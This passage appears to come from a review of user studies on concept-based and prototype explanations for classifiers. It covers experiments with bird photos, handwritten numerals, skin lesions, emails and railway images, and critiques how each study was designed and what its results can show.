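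The researchers then showed participants mock-ups of four kinds of explanation for three of Merlin's identifications, two of which were wrong. The concept version listed attributes such as "long beak" and "white body", with numbers for how much each counted for or against the species. Most participants liked it because birdwatchers learn and teach in the same way. One novice and one expert said it would help them catch errors, for instance if it listed red feathers for a bird that had none, which even a beginner can check.

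The four people who complained that the concepts were too general all had medium or high knowledge of birds. They wanted birdwatchers' terms, and one listed "rump", "wingbars" and "cap". This makes concepts hard to choose, because the terms that separate similar species are often the ones that novices do not know. A study in which lay people find "white body" clear and helpful may favour a vocabulary that experts would find useless. In *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), the researchers took the precaution of discussing the wording with two experienced conservationists and a biologist before asking bird experts to rank explanations. They also translated the wording into German for the participants.

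The numbers caused a different problem, because knowing about birds does not help anyone interpret a coefficient of 1.7. One participant, who worked with AI and had medium knowledge of birds, said, "I have no idea what any of the numbers mean". Four people found the concept format overwhelming. Three of them knew little about AI, including one who was a bird expert. Fourteen participants, from all three levels of bird knowledge, counted prototype explanations among their favourites, because these marked the relevant parts of the bird in the user's own photograph.

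Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's model, so they designed the mock-ups themselves. Participants made no decisions using the mock-ups, so the study did not measure whether any explanation improved identification. The interviews provide good evidence about preferences and vocabulary, but the claim that experts would perform better with more specific concepts is only an inference.

### The same people with familiar and unfamiliar material

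Experts and novices differ in age, interests and confidence as well as knowledge. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) avoided these differences by testing the same people on familiar and unfamiliar material. They recruited 96 native English speakers through Prolific and showed them handwritten numerals that an AI model had classified. Half were Arabic numerals and half were from Kannada, a language of southern India. Each explanation consisted of three similar images from the model's training data, rather than concepts.

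Participants first saw a standard version of each numeral with its label. They then rated, on five-point scales, whether each of 42 classifications was correct and how helpful the explanation was. The model was wrong in 18 of the 42, far more often than in normal use, because the researchers wanted enough errors to study.

| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
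| Wrong classifications recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Mean helpfulness rating, correct classifications | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Mean helpfulness rating, wrong classifications | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Mean time on wrong classifications | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

Unfamiliarity made errors much harder to spot but made less difference to recognising correct answers. Someone who does not know how much a numeral can vary cannot tell an odd version of it from a different numeral. Participants did not spend longer on the Kannada errors, though, and their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the two scripts. They also rated the explanations for wrong Kannada classifications as fairly helpful while missing most of the errors. (The percentages for correct classifications appear to leave out neutral ratings, of which there were more for Kannada, so the true gap in recognition may be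 a little larger.)

Ford and Keane's result is strong evidence that familiarity affects whether people can check a model's answer. The Kannada numerals may be easier to confuse with one another, although Ford and Keane matched the two sets on a computed measure of visual similarity. Testing Kannada readers on the same images would settle this. They also conclude that the examples failed to help people find errors in the unfamiliar script, but every participant saw examples, so there was no group without them for comparison. The result also doesn't translate directly to concepts, because a list of attributes might tell a novice where to look or might give them more things they cannot check.

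### Lay people with medical concepts

In *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) asked 280 lay people, recruited through Prolific, to judge whether 14 skin lesions were malignant or benign. Of the participants, 166 reported no experience or knowledge of skin cancer. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The AI was right about ten of the 14 lesions.

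One group of participants saw only the advice. A second group also saw concepts that dermatologists use, such as "blue-whitish veil" and "streaks", with a note on how strong the evidence was. A third group read sentences stating which diagnosis each concept indicated. The last two groups saw these sentences with an everyday analogy, one group automatically and the other on request. For example, a type of streak that was a definite sign of malignancy might be compared to a beak, which is a definite sign of a bird.

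| Support | Final accuracy | Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 63% | 53% | 32% |
| Concepts | 64% | 49% | 48% |
| Concepts with their meaning for the diagnosis | 65% | 70% | 35% |
| The same with analogies | 62% | 54% | 39% |
| The same with analogies on request | 63% | 58% | 43% |

Final accuracy was almost the same in every group and below the AI's 71%. Participants who were told what the concepts implied were significantly more willing to accept correct advice than those given advice alone, plain concepts or automatic analogies. They were also less likely than those given plain concepts to stick to a correct answer when the AI was wrong, though the groups did not differ significantly on that measure. People without a rule of their own may have adopted the one in the explanation.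 Across all groups, the AI's advice raised accuracy from 56% to 80% on the ten lesions the AI got right and lowered it from 40% to 22% on the four it got wrong.

The analogies did not help people learn which concepts indicated which diagnosis, and only 39% of those who saw them found them helpful. This is less surprising given that the comparison with a beak shows how strongly a concept counts, but does not help anyone recognise a streak on a photograph of skin. Participants had a separate overview with an example image of each concept to help them recognise it. Among people who found the explanations unhelpful, 42% said they lacked the knowledge to interpret them, which was the most common reason.

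He and colleagues conclude that a knowledge gap prevents lay people from understanding concept explanations. The participants' comments support this, but the study had no expert group to show whether people with that knowledge would have done better. The researchers also widened the gap by replacing words such as "irregular" and "atypical" with "type 1" and "type 2", because the original names would have hinted at the diagnosis. This made learning easier to measure, but it removed help that a patient reading a real explanation would have had.

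### Expertise compared within one domain

The best evidence that expertise reduces reliance on AI comes from studies that compare people with more and less knowledge on the same task. In the skin-lesion experiment, participants who reported more knowledge of skin cancer switched to the AI's answer less often after first disagreeing with it. The correlation was weak (−0.175), knowledge was self-reported, and few participants were real experts. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an exploratory analysis of investment advice from an AI that gave no concept explanations. People with more investment expertise were less swayed by the advice on every behavioural measure, even though they rated it higher on moral trust. A trust questionnaire alone would therefore have given the wrong impression of who relied on it more.

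Expertise may also protect people from bad explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants identified birds with AI support and some received deliberately wrong explanations. The wrong explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts. Experts may have checked the explanations against the birds or simply ignored them, and the result does not show which.

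The pattern is less clear in medicine. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 25 papers whose participants differed in domain experience, and their results were mixed. The reviewers suggest that less experienced participants may have used the studies to test their own skills. A junior doctor who wants to practise might ignore advice in a study that they would accept on a busy ward.

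Two studies of dermatologists tested whether concept explanations help experts at all by comparing AI with and without explanations, a comparison that Furby and colleagues did not make. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) found that dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when the AI gave explanations specific to their field than when it gave none. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and moles. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, by 2.8 percentage points over AI without explanations.

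These results suggest that experts can gain from explanations even when they already know the concepts. But neither comparison included lay people, so neither shows whether experts gain more or less than others. For concept explanations, that difference is still inferred from studies with different tasks and models. Measuring it would require giving dermatologists and lay people the same images and model, with some in each group seeing only the model's label.

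## Bird species, card games and other test domains

Researchers usually test CBMs on Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They have also tested concept explanations on card games, emails, invented animals and railway scenes. Anyone can check a concept at a glance in some of these domains, while specialists disagree about concepts in others. The domains also differ in how far a correct list of concepts determines the answer.

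### Why researchers use birds

To train a CBM, researchers need concept labels for their images as well as the final labels. CUB supplies both, with 312 visual attributes for each photograph, such as wing colour and beak shape. It also gives the positions of 15 body parts and records whether each is visible, so researchers can check whether a model's prediction of "striped breast" depends on the part of the image showing the breast. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) calls CUB the standard dataset for studying CBMs. Medicine has no equally convenient dataset. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) describes concept labels for skin images as scattered across dissimilar datasets, which researchers have to harmonise before comparing concepts on a large scale.

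Birds also suit lay participants, who can rarely name a species of sparrow but can see whether its throat is white. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a second popular dataset, with 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes, but an explanation could hardly improve people's answers there because most adults can already tell a zebra from a dolphin. Koh and colleagues expected interventions to be particularly useful when a person can identify the concepts more easily than the label, as with birds. A dermatologist often recognises the disease as readily as its features, and a patient may recognise neither, so a gain measured with birds may not appear with either. Paid participants sorting sparrows also don't have the same interest in the answer as users of the Merlin app, for whom identifying birds is a real activity.

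### A striped breast on a bird seen from behind

Each CUB photograph was labelled by a single Amazon Mechanical Turk worker, and the attribute labels were noisy. Koh and colleagues reduced the noise by using a majority vote to give all photographs of a species the same concepts. As a result, a Savannah sparrow photographed from behind still counts as having a striped breast. The vote also removes real variation within a species, such as differences in plumage between males and females. They then dropped concepts that applied to fewer than ten species, leaving 112 of the 312, and most later work uses this version.

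Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species-level labels with the original labels for each photograph. The two agreed on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers had marked as definite raised agreement to just 84%, so workers' uncertainty does not explain most of the mismatch. Some of the mismatch comes from workers' mistakes, such as labelling a bird's tail when the photograph shows only its head.

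A model that relied only on what each photograph shows would therefore match the species-level labels about 82% of the time. The standard CBM in the audit matched 95%, which requires recognising the species from other cues and filling in its typical concepts. Saralajew and colleagues found direct signs of this in a model that computes each concept score from a small patch of the image. When they trained it on species-level labels, the patch with the strongest response lay near the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model was often using the head, which is distinctive for the species, to predict belly colour. Training on labels for individual photographs changed the figures to 59% and 46%.

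They also blurred the relevant body part and measured how the concept scores changed in a concept embedding model, a variant of the CBM that stores extra information about each concept in a vector. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores fell by only 0.034 on average, although the blurring changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. A user could therefore see the predicted species change while the concept scores meant to explain it stayed nearly the same.

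This matters for interventions because f usually learns from the concept values that g produces. If the value for "striped breast" actually reflects the shape of the head, f learns to use it as general evidence about the species, and a user who corrects it after looking at the breast enters a number that means something different. Saralajew and colleagues did not test interventions, so this is a prediction. It applies less to models like that of Bogani and colleagues, who trained f on annotated concept values instead of g's output. Even there, the interface could show "striped chest" in blue for a bird whose chest is out of sight.

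This fault comes from how researchers prepared CUB, and other datasets don't necessarily have it. In the knee x-ray data that Koh and colleagues used, radiologists assessed the concepts in each image, so two knees with equally severe arthritis could have different concept labels.

### One experiment with emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran the same experiment in two domains, emails and sparrows, which makes their work the best available evidence on how the choice of domain affects a study of CBMs. The final samples contained 705 people, about half in each domain. The researchers expected people to find emails familiar but the email concepts vague, and to find the sparrow task unfamiliar but its concepts easy for anyone to see.

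Each model used six concepts, three for each class, because a longer list might have overloaded participants. In the email model, "problem alert", "time pressure" and "attachment interaction" pointed to fraud, while "update notification", "operational tone" and "reply request" pointed to a legitimate message. Both domains had the four kinds of support described earlier for the sparrows.

Each participant judged ten items, five from each class. The researchers chose items so that the model labelled eight correctly and two incorrectly. A participant who accepted every label would therefore score 80%, which was close to the sparrow model's accuracy on its test images (81.4%) but well below the email model's (92.3%).

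| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows the model got right | Sparrows the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label alone | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures in the last column are calculated from the previous two columns and could be off by four or five points because of rounding.

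With emails, all three kinds of AI support improved accuracy over no AI and did not differ significantly from each other. With sparrows, the two groups that saw concepts were not significantly more accurate than the group that saw only the label (p = 1 without interventions and 0.637 with them), although only the groups with concepts did significantly better than the group without AI. When the researchers compared everyone they had assigned, they found no reliable gain in overall accuracy from adding concepts to a label in either domain. The best groups scored only three points more than someone who always agreed with the model.

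Concepts did help on emails that the model mislabeled, where people who saw the concepts but could not change them answered correctly 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). The concepts showed no such benefit with the sparrows, although they should have been easier to check there. When the model misidentified a sparrow, all three groups with AI appear to have done worse than the group without it, but these differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

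The instructions complicate the comparison further. The two groups that saw concepts began by reading a list of the six features, which explained each one and gave the class it predicted. For the birds, pictures also showed where on the body to look. The other two groups had only the example photographs. The concept groups could therefore have relied on their instructions and ignored the coloured boxes. Giving all four groups the same instructions would show how much of the benefit came from the model's concepts.

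### The participants who never clicked

Participants who could change concepts made an average of 9.6 changes over the ten sparrows and 6.9 over the ten emails. They were more likely to change concepts the model had got wrong (33% for sparrows and 22% for emails) than those it had got right (5% and 9%).

Participants' final answers on sparrows were correct 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% of the time when they had changed none. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Participants chose when to change concepts, so the sparrow result does not prove that changing them helped. They may have made changes mainly on photographs where the model's mistake was obvious, which would also have made the right answer easier to find.

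About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did (30 of 86 with sparrows and 31 of 87 with emails). When Bogani and colleagues left these people out of the sparrow results, accuracy in the group with changeable concepts rose from 83% to 86%, and its advantage over the group with the label alone became significant (p = 0.049). This result is the main support for their claim that interaction makes CBMs more useful than a plain label.

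But the exclusion makes the comparison unfair. The published averages imply that the 30 people who never clicked scored about 77%, and some of them may have been less interested in the task. The label-only group presumably included similar people, but they had nothing to click, so the researchers could not identify and remove them.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement with emails. Their own regressions weaken this argument. The exclusion raised the odds ratio for a correct answer, relative to the label-only group, from 1.15 to 1.41 with emails and from 1.39 to 1.89 with sparrows. The increase was larger for sparrows, but it appeared in both domains, as one would expect if people who click are generally more careful. A fairer test would require everyone in the group to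 review the concepts before answering, and would give the label-only group an equally demanding step.

### Screened photographs and renamed concepts

Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, can identify the concepts easily and engage with them. Some of their data fit this account. Participants gave the highest confidence rating to 25% of their email answers but 12% of their sparrow answers, although unaided accuracy was similar on the two tasks. Two of the researchers independently checked which concepts were present and agreed on 90% of the judgements for birds and 74% for emails.

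But the domains differed in other ways, including how well the models detected concepts. The email model found "attachment interaction" in only 7% of the test emails that had that label, and "reply request" in 24%. Users may have gained little from correcting concepts because the detector was poor, whether or not the concepts were fuzzy. The sparrow model also made errors, detecting a striped breast in about 54 of the 59 test photographs when only the 30 Savannah sparrows counted as striped. To separate the effects of familiarity and clarity, researchers would need at least two more conditions, a familiar task with clear concepts and an unfamiliar one with fuzzy concepts.

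The bird concepts also changed names between training and the experiment. The model learned "crested head" from photographs labelled "brown crown", and "warm-coloured eyebrow" from labels for the nape, the back of the neck. A bird can have a brown crown without a crest, so a careful participant might see an error when the model had correctly detected what it learned. A click would still push the label towards the species the instructions linked to the feature, so the mismatch would affect people's view of the explanation more than the direction of their corrections.

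Because of CUB's annotation problem, the researchers hand-picked the photographs. They kept only images in which every relevant part of the bird was clearly visible, rejected birds that faced away from the camera, and checked the concept labels themselves. This was sensible for testing whether people benefit from concepts they can see, but it removed cases where a user must decide whether a feature is absent or hidden. The interface also had no setting for "cannot tell". The results therefore apply to screened photographs, and many of a birdwatcher's own pictures would fail the screening. Repeating the experiment with a random sample of CUB photographs would show how much the screening affected the results.

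### Invented animals with a known answer

With real photographs, nobody knows exactly which features a neural network uses, so it is hard to tell whether a user has understood the network. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, avoided this problem by generating pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. The animals differ in whether their legs point inwards or outwards. Colour and block shape also correlate with the type of animal, but background and posture do not. The researchers could then alter one attribute at a time and measure its effect on the network. Altering the legs reversed the network's answer in 42% of cases, and altering the colour reversed it in 7%. Altering the background reversed it in under 3%, with no consistent direction.

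Crowdworkers with academic degrees judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the network. As a baseline, one group saw 50 images without an explanation, arranged in columns by the network's confidence that each showed a Peeky or a Stretchy. A second group saw how images changed as the researchers shifted the network's answer from one animal towards the other. A third saw concepts, which in this study were patterns that an algorithm had found in the network's internal activity. Each concept appeared as highlighted regions in example images, without a name.

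The researchers kept 192 of the 240 people who finished, removing those whose written answers showed copying or serious misunderstanding. The baseline group judged 81% of the attributes correctly, the group with changing images 84%, and the concept group 32%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. They removed the most people from the concept group (21 of 80), and those who remained had given acceptable written answers, so the removals do not explain its low score.

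A score so far below chance means the explanations misled people. In the concept group, 81% called the irrelevant background relevant, and 68% called the colour irrelevant. Highlighting a region cannot show whether the network uses the region's colour or its shape, since both occupy the same pixels. One participant complained that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted".

The result is strong evidence against this way of presenting concepts when features overlap, but weak evidence about CBMs, because participants could have seen directly from a list with a box for "colour" that the network could use colour. Sixt and colleagues had also designed the animals to challenge methods that highlight regions, and predicted the concepts would do worse than the baseline. They argue that a method that fails on these simple pictures would probably fail on natural photographs with overlapping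 features. That is reasonable, but success on the invented animals would be much weaker evidence of success elsewhere, because nobody has prior beliefs about a Peeky. Doctors have strong beliefs about which features indicate melanoma, and might read those beliefs into an explanation.

### A railway study without railway staff

A study about a dangerous situation can still have low stakes. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), supported by the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, asked people to rate how well a simulated AI classified images of trespassers near railway tracks as dangerous or not. A mistake in this task on a real railway could kill someone, but nothing the participants did could affect a train. Each set of images appeared once with the decision "dangerous" and once with "not dangerous", so there was no consistent system for participants to learn about.

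The 59 participants were recruited through a Dresden university's participant pool and received course credit or €10 an hour. They were aged 19 to 61, so not all were typical students, but Müller and Klausing describe them as novices and list the lack of railway safety experts as a limitation.

Each decision was explained with five other images that the AI supposedly treated as similar. These either matched the original or differed from it in the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced, their action, and the background. If all five images had the same background as the original, this suggested that the AI relied on the background and could fail in a new location. The instructions warned that explanation images could be too similar to the original.

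Participants gave higher ratings when the relevant features matched, by about 12 points out of 100 for distance, 8 for direction and 6 for action. The difference for the background was 1.4 points and not significant. Of the 59 people, 40 had no clear preference about the background, 14 preferred it to match and five preferred it to vary. Müller and Klausing conclude that people may not recognise when an AI relies on irrelevant features. They also suggest that participants may have been judging which features matter for danger, a simpler question than which features the AI used.

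Train drivers might respond differently, because real surroundings help them predict danger. The background was irrelevant by design in the experiment, since the researchers took all the images at a railway testing facility where it varied only superficially. A driver might have a good professional reason to prefer matching backgrounds that a novice lacks.

An earlier experiment by Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, had similar limits, with 33 people from the same pool and explanations the researcher put together by hand. Müller points out that most user studies of concepts involve concrete things such as birds, which people can recognise by their parts. This experiment added realism by studying danger, which depends on relations, such as whether a person is walking towards the tracks or away from them. Railway experiments with novices can show whether people understand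 explanations of such relations, but not whether railway staff would make safer decisions with them.

Medical papers can have the same gap between subject and evidence. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026), one radiologist, a specialist in the field, rated the model's reasoning on 20 breast-imaging cases. One person's ratings cannot show whether other radiologists would agree or diagnose more accurately with the system. *ReCAP* (2026) proposes a method for choosing which concepts to check during a diagnosis, but leaves testing its explanations with clinicians to future work.

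### What changes between birds and medicine

The domains differ most obviously in how far people agree that a concept is present. Anyone who can read the cards will agree in Blackjack, whereas even specialists often disagree in dermatology. In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (Kentley, Weber and colleagues, 2023), 20 experts labeled 31 features in 248 magnified images of moles and melanomas, with five experts for each image. Agreement was poor to moderate for all but seven features. Even after the researchers merged similar features into broad groups, the median kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) was only 0.30 for dots, though it reached 0.77 for blood vessels. These conditions were also unusually good, because clinicians had submitted the images as clear examples of particular features.

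The 90% agreement on sparrow concepts is a raw percentage, so it can't be compared directly with kappa values. If each concept were present half the time, 90% would equal a kappa of 0.8, and the 74% for emails would equal about 0.5. On that assumption, agreement on the sparrow concepts was about as high as agreement on blood vessels on skin, and agreement on the email concepts was higher than agreement on dots.

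Training does not remove the disagreement. Kentley and colleagues gave the same images to users of a medical labelling app and found a similar pattern, with lower agreement on dots and globules than on vessels. (They call these users untrained, but half of the 190 who described themselves were doctors or medical students.) With a CBM, one dermatologist might switch off "dots" while another leaves it on, and the model could give them different diagnoses for the same patient. Bogani and colleagues come closest to testing how such disagreement affects users, but their emails and birds differed in many ways besides clarity. A direct test could compare a model that uses high-agreement concepts with one that uses low-agreement concepts on the same skin images.

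Birds and skin diseases also differ in how well a correct set of concepts identifies them. In the standard version of CUB, every species has its own combination of concepts, so a complete and correct list always identifies the bird. This is partly because of the majority vote. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original labels for each photograph, the best identified only 37.5% of the birds. Skin diseases, by contrast, can share a description. *DermKG* (2026), which links 48 concepts to 113 skin diseases, finds that concepts alone limit how accurately anyone can name the exact disease, but are much less limiting for its broad category. A doctor who corrects every concept may therefore still receive the wrong diagnosis from the model.

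Doctors can also use information that is not in the image. *Lesion- and Patient-Related Variables May Provide Additional Clues during Dermoscopic Assessment* examined medical records as well as images of blue naevi, a kind of mole. Birdwatchers likewise use song, season and place. Bogani and colleagues deleted this kind of information, the senders' addresses, from their emails for every group, so the experiment cannot show how much the concepts would have mattered if participants had also seen the addresses. Repeating it with addresses for half the participants would be an inexpensive way to find out.

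Bogani and colleagues' two experiments also differ from medical practice in how common each class is. Participants saw equal numbers from each class, whereas most moles a dermatologist examines are harmless. The researchers did not vary these proportions, so their results do not show whether concepts would help people find a rare class or mainly produce false alarms.

In medicine, mistakes also vary more in how much harm they do. Confusing two sparrows is equally harmless in either direction, but missing a melanoma is usually far worse than removing a harmless growth. The clinicians in Furby and colleagues' study recognised melanomas more reliably than harmless growths, as one would expect of cautious doctors. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so a concept explanation that led such doctors to call more growths harmless could raise their score while leaving more cancers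 untreated. Neither Furby and colleagues nor Bogani and colleagues varied the consequences of a mistake. Bogani and colleagues offered a £5 bonus to the five most accurate people in each group, so spotting a fraudulent email counted exactly as much as recognising a legitimate one.

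## Proxy tasks compared with real decisions

In the sparrow and email experiments, participants made the decisions themselves and could use or ignore the model's help. Many other studies of concept explanations use proxy tasks, such as naming a concept or predicting the model's output. These tasks test abilities that may help with a decision, but someone who can find a striped chest when asked may not look for one when identifying a bird in a picture.

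### From naming a concept to making a decision

The table lists the usual tasks, starting with those furthest from real use.

| Task | Typical question | What success shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a concept | Which of these images is the odd one out? | People see something that the other images share | Whether the model responds to the same thing, and whether it affects the label |
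| Rate an explanation | How clear is this, from 1 to 5? | People find the explanation clear | Whether they have understood it correctly |
| Predict the model | What will the model say? | People can anticipate the model | Whether they can tell when it is wrong |
| Judge the model | Is this prediction correct? | People can spot errors when asked to look for them | Whether they would look without a prompt |
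| Make the decision | Which species is this? | The support improves decisions under the study's conditions | Why it helps, and whether it would help other users |

The order is only approximate, because a simple task can be one step of a realistic one. In the study in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), participants saw an image and the name of a concept and were asked whether the concept was in the image. A user has to answer the same question before correcting a CBM. The study cannot show whether users would check a concept without being asked.

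### Recognising and rating concepts

Researchers often use odd-one-out tests when an algorithm has found concepts without human labels, since nobody knows whether such concepts will make sense to people. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), 30 people looked at sets of six images and picked the one that did not belong. Fifteen questions used the algorithm's concepts and another 15 used concepts that people had labelled, for comparison. *CRAFT* (2022) reports a similar test in which 73 people each looked for 30 intruders, half among images of a concept and half among images of a narrower sub-concept.

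A correct answer shows that the remaining images have something in common, but participants may have noticed something different from what the model detects. In a sample question from De Santis and colleagues, the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so participants would choose the same image whether they looked at colour or the kind of animal. Asking participants to name the concept, as De Santis and colleagues also did, helps to show which feature they noticed. Neither task shows whether the concept affects the model's predictions, since a model could detect coral perfectly and give it no weight in any of them.

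Ratings are even easier to collect. Participants in the *ProDG* (2026) study rated how closely a generated prototype resembled the input image on a scale from 1 to 5. They also chose between an explanation based on the model's strongest classes and one based on random classes. Only the choice has a right answer, so it provides better evidence that the explanation carries information about the image.

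*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses several of these tasks to compare its method, ECO-Concept, with three earlier methods that also find concepts in texts without human labels. The table gives the results for beer reviews. In one task, participants looked for the odd one out among four texts, and in another they predicted a model's output from its explanation.

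| Explanation | Found the odd one out | Predicted the output | Mean confidence in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.8% | 4.52 |
| Concept-Shap | 48.3% | 83.3% | 4.22 |
| ProtoTEx | 50.0% | 95.0% | 4.28 |
| Cockatiel | 63.3% | 96.7% | 4.13 |
| ECO-Concept | 75.0% | 98.3% | 4.45 |

ECO-Concept did best on both tasks, but the other results show that the tasks are only loosely connected. Concept-Shap and ProtoTEx had almost the same odd-one-out score, yet people predicted outputs far better with ProtoTEx. This may be partly because ProtoTEx is a model in its own right, while Concept-Shap explains an existing one. People also gave ProtoTEx's concepts the lowest ratings on most of the seven datasets, so a researcher who collected only ratings would have dismissed it. People were most confident when they had no explanation, although their accuracy was lowest in that condition.

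### Predicting the model's output

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) defines forward simulation as a task in which people predict a model's output. A prediction is correct if it matches that output, even if the model is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes it, people see an input with its output and explanation, then predict what the model would do if the input changed.

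High scores are hard to interpret when the model is usually right, because anyone who knows the subject can predict its answers by answering the question themselves. Sun and colleagues' participants scored 81% on the beer reviews without any explanation, and the model classified 88.5% of reviews correctly. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), researchers have turned to language models as simulated participants because human studies are difficult to scale, but these models can also predict the answers without using the explanations.

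An explanation can also reveal the answer. If a CBM displays its concepts with their weights, a participant can add up the numbers and predict the label without looking at the bird. A perfect score would then show that the participant understood f, the step from concepts to label, but not whether they could catch the errors that interventions are meant to correct, which occur in g, the step from photograph to concepts.

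### HIVE and the task of judging a prediction

Asking people whether a prediction is right brings a study closer to what a user needs. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) developed two such tasks and used them in 19 studies, each with 50 Mechanical Turk participants. They tested two systems that explain with heatmaps and two that match image parts to prototypes. The prototype systems were ProtoPNet, from *This Looks Like That*, and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

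In the agreement task, participants see the explanation for one prediction and say how confident they are that the prediction is correct. In the distinction task, they see explanations for four different predictions about the same photograph and try to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the species names in both tasks so that participants had to rely on the explanations. The table shows the results on CUB for the prototype systems and for Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method.

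| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions judged correct | 73.2% | 66.0% | 72.4% |
| Wrong predictions judged correct | 53.6% | 62.8% | 67.2% |
| Correct prediction picked from four, when the model was right | 54.5% | 33.8% | 71.2% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to accept a prediction that comes with an explanation. The cause is less clear than the result, because no group judged predictions without explanations, and participants may simply have assumed that an AI is usually right. Kim and colleagues left out such a group because, with the species names hidden, it would have had no relevant information. HIVE therefore measures what an explanation conveys by itself. A decision study in which some participants see only the label can measure what an explanation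 adds to it.

Participants in HIVE also saw simplified explanations. ProtoPNet explains each prediction with ten prototypes, each with a source image, a heatmap, a similarity score and a weight, but HIVE showed only the matched image parts. ProtoTree takes up to ten steps to reach a species, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies. HIVE therefore showed participants the model's path and had them make only the last two choices. These changes probably helped the prototype systems, but real users would face the full versions.

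ProtoTree's low score more likely came from a mismatch between its similarity scores and what participants thought looked alike than from confusion about decision trees. The correlation between its similarity scores and participants' own ratings was only 0.06, and people cannot check a resemblance they do not see. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple tree correctly, so they seem to have understood how decision trees work.

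Participants rated their understanding of the methods at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after learning their scores. Even then, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as autonomous driving. A survey of preferences would have made these explanations look far more useful than the distinction task did.

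### Objections to HIVE

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) criticises HIVE on several grounds. HIVE covered only two prototype systems and one dataset, and it relied on fine-grained ratings, which people interpret differently. Its rectangles around prototypes often covered more of the image than the model had used. It also grouped prototypes by species and hid the scores that the model adds up, so participants did not follow the model's procedure. The participants also had no evident knowledge of the differences between 200 kinds of bird.

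The objection about hidden scores is strong, because ProtoPNet weighs its matches and participants had to guess which ones counted. The objection about bird knowledge is partly unfair, because Kim and colleagues chose birds so that participants could not answer from memory. But participants' lack of bird knowledge still affects what a low score means, since a birdwatcher who knows which markings separate two species might have succeeded with the same explanations. Kim and colleagues describe their setup as "still far from real-world uses" and say an ideal evaluation would involve domain experts or actual users.

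Davoodi and colleagues designed a replacement in which participants saw, in order, the ten prototypes that matched an image most strongly. Each prototype had a relative confidence score and a number standing for its species. Participants then guessed which species the model had chosen. They were right 96% of the time with ProtoPNet and 49% with ProtoPool, whose prototypes can each belong to several species.

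The 96% and HIVE's 54.5% for the same system come from tasks too different for one result to rebut the other. Participants could find the model's choice by checking which species number appeared most often near the top of the list, without examining the birds. The study also included only images for which the ten prototypes alone led to the model's usual answer. Although people could predict nearly all of ProtoPNet's decisions, participants in a separate experiment accepted only 40% of its pairs when asked whether each prototype resembled the region that the model had matched it to.

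### The same tasks in 2026

Researchers still use HIVE's tasks with CUB. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, November 2026) reports a pilot study of 33 people that tested a new classifier, IsoPartFormer. The classifier processes each part of a bird separately, so that evidence credited to the wing cannot come from the head. This addresses a fault like the one Saralajew and colleagues found in concept models trained on CUB.

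Each participant answered three questions per method in each task, which gave 99 answers per method and task. Balanced accuracy in the last row averages the success rates on correct and incorrect predictions, so guessing would score 50%.

| | IsoPartFormer | Grad-CAM | ProtoViT | PDiscoFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
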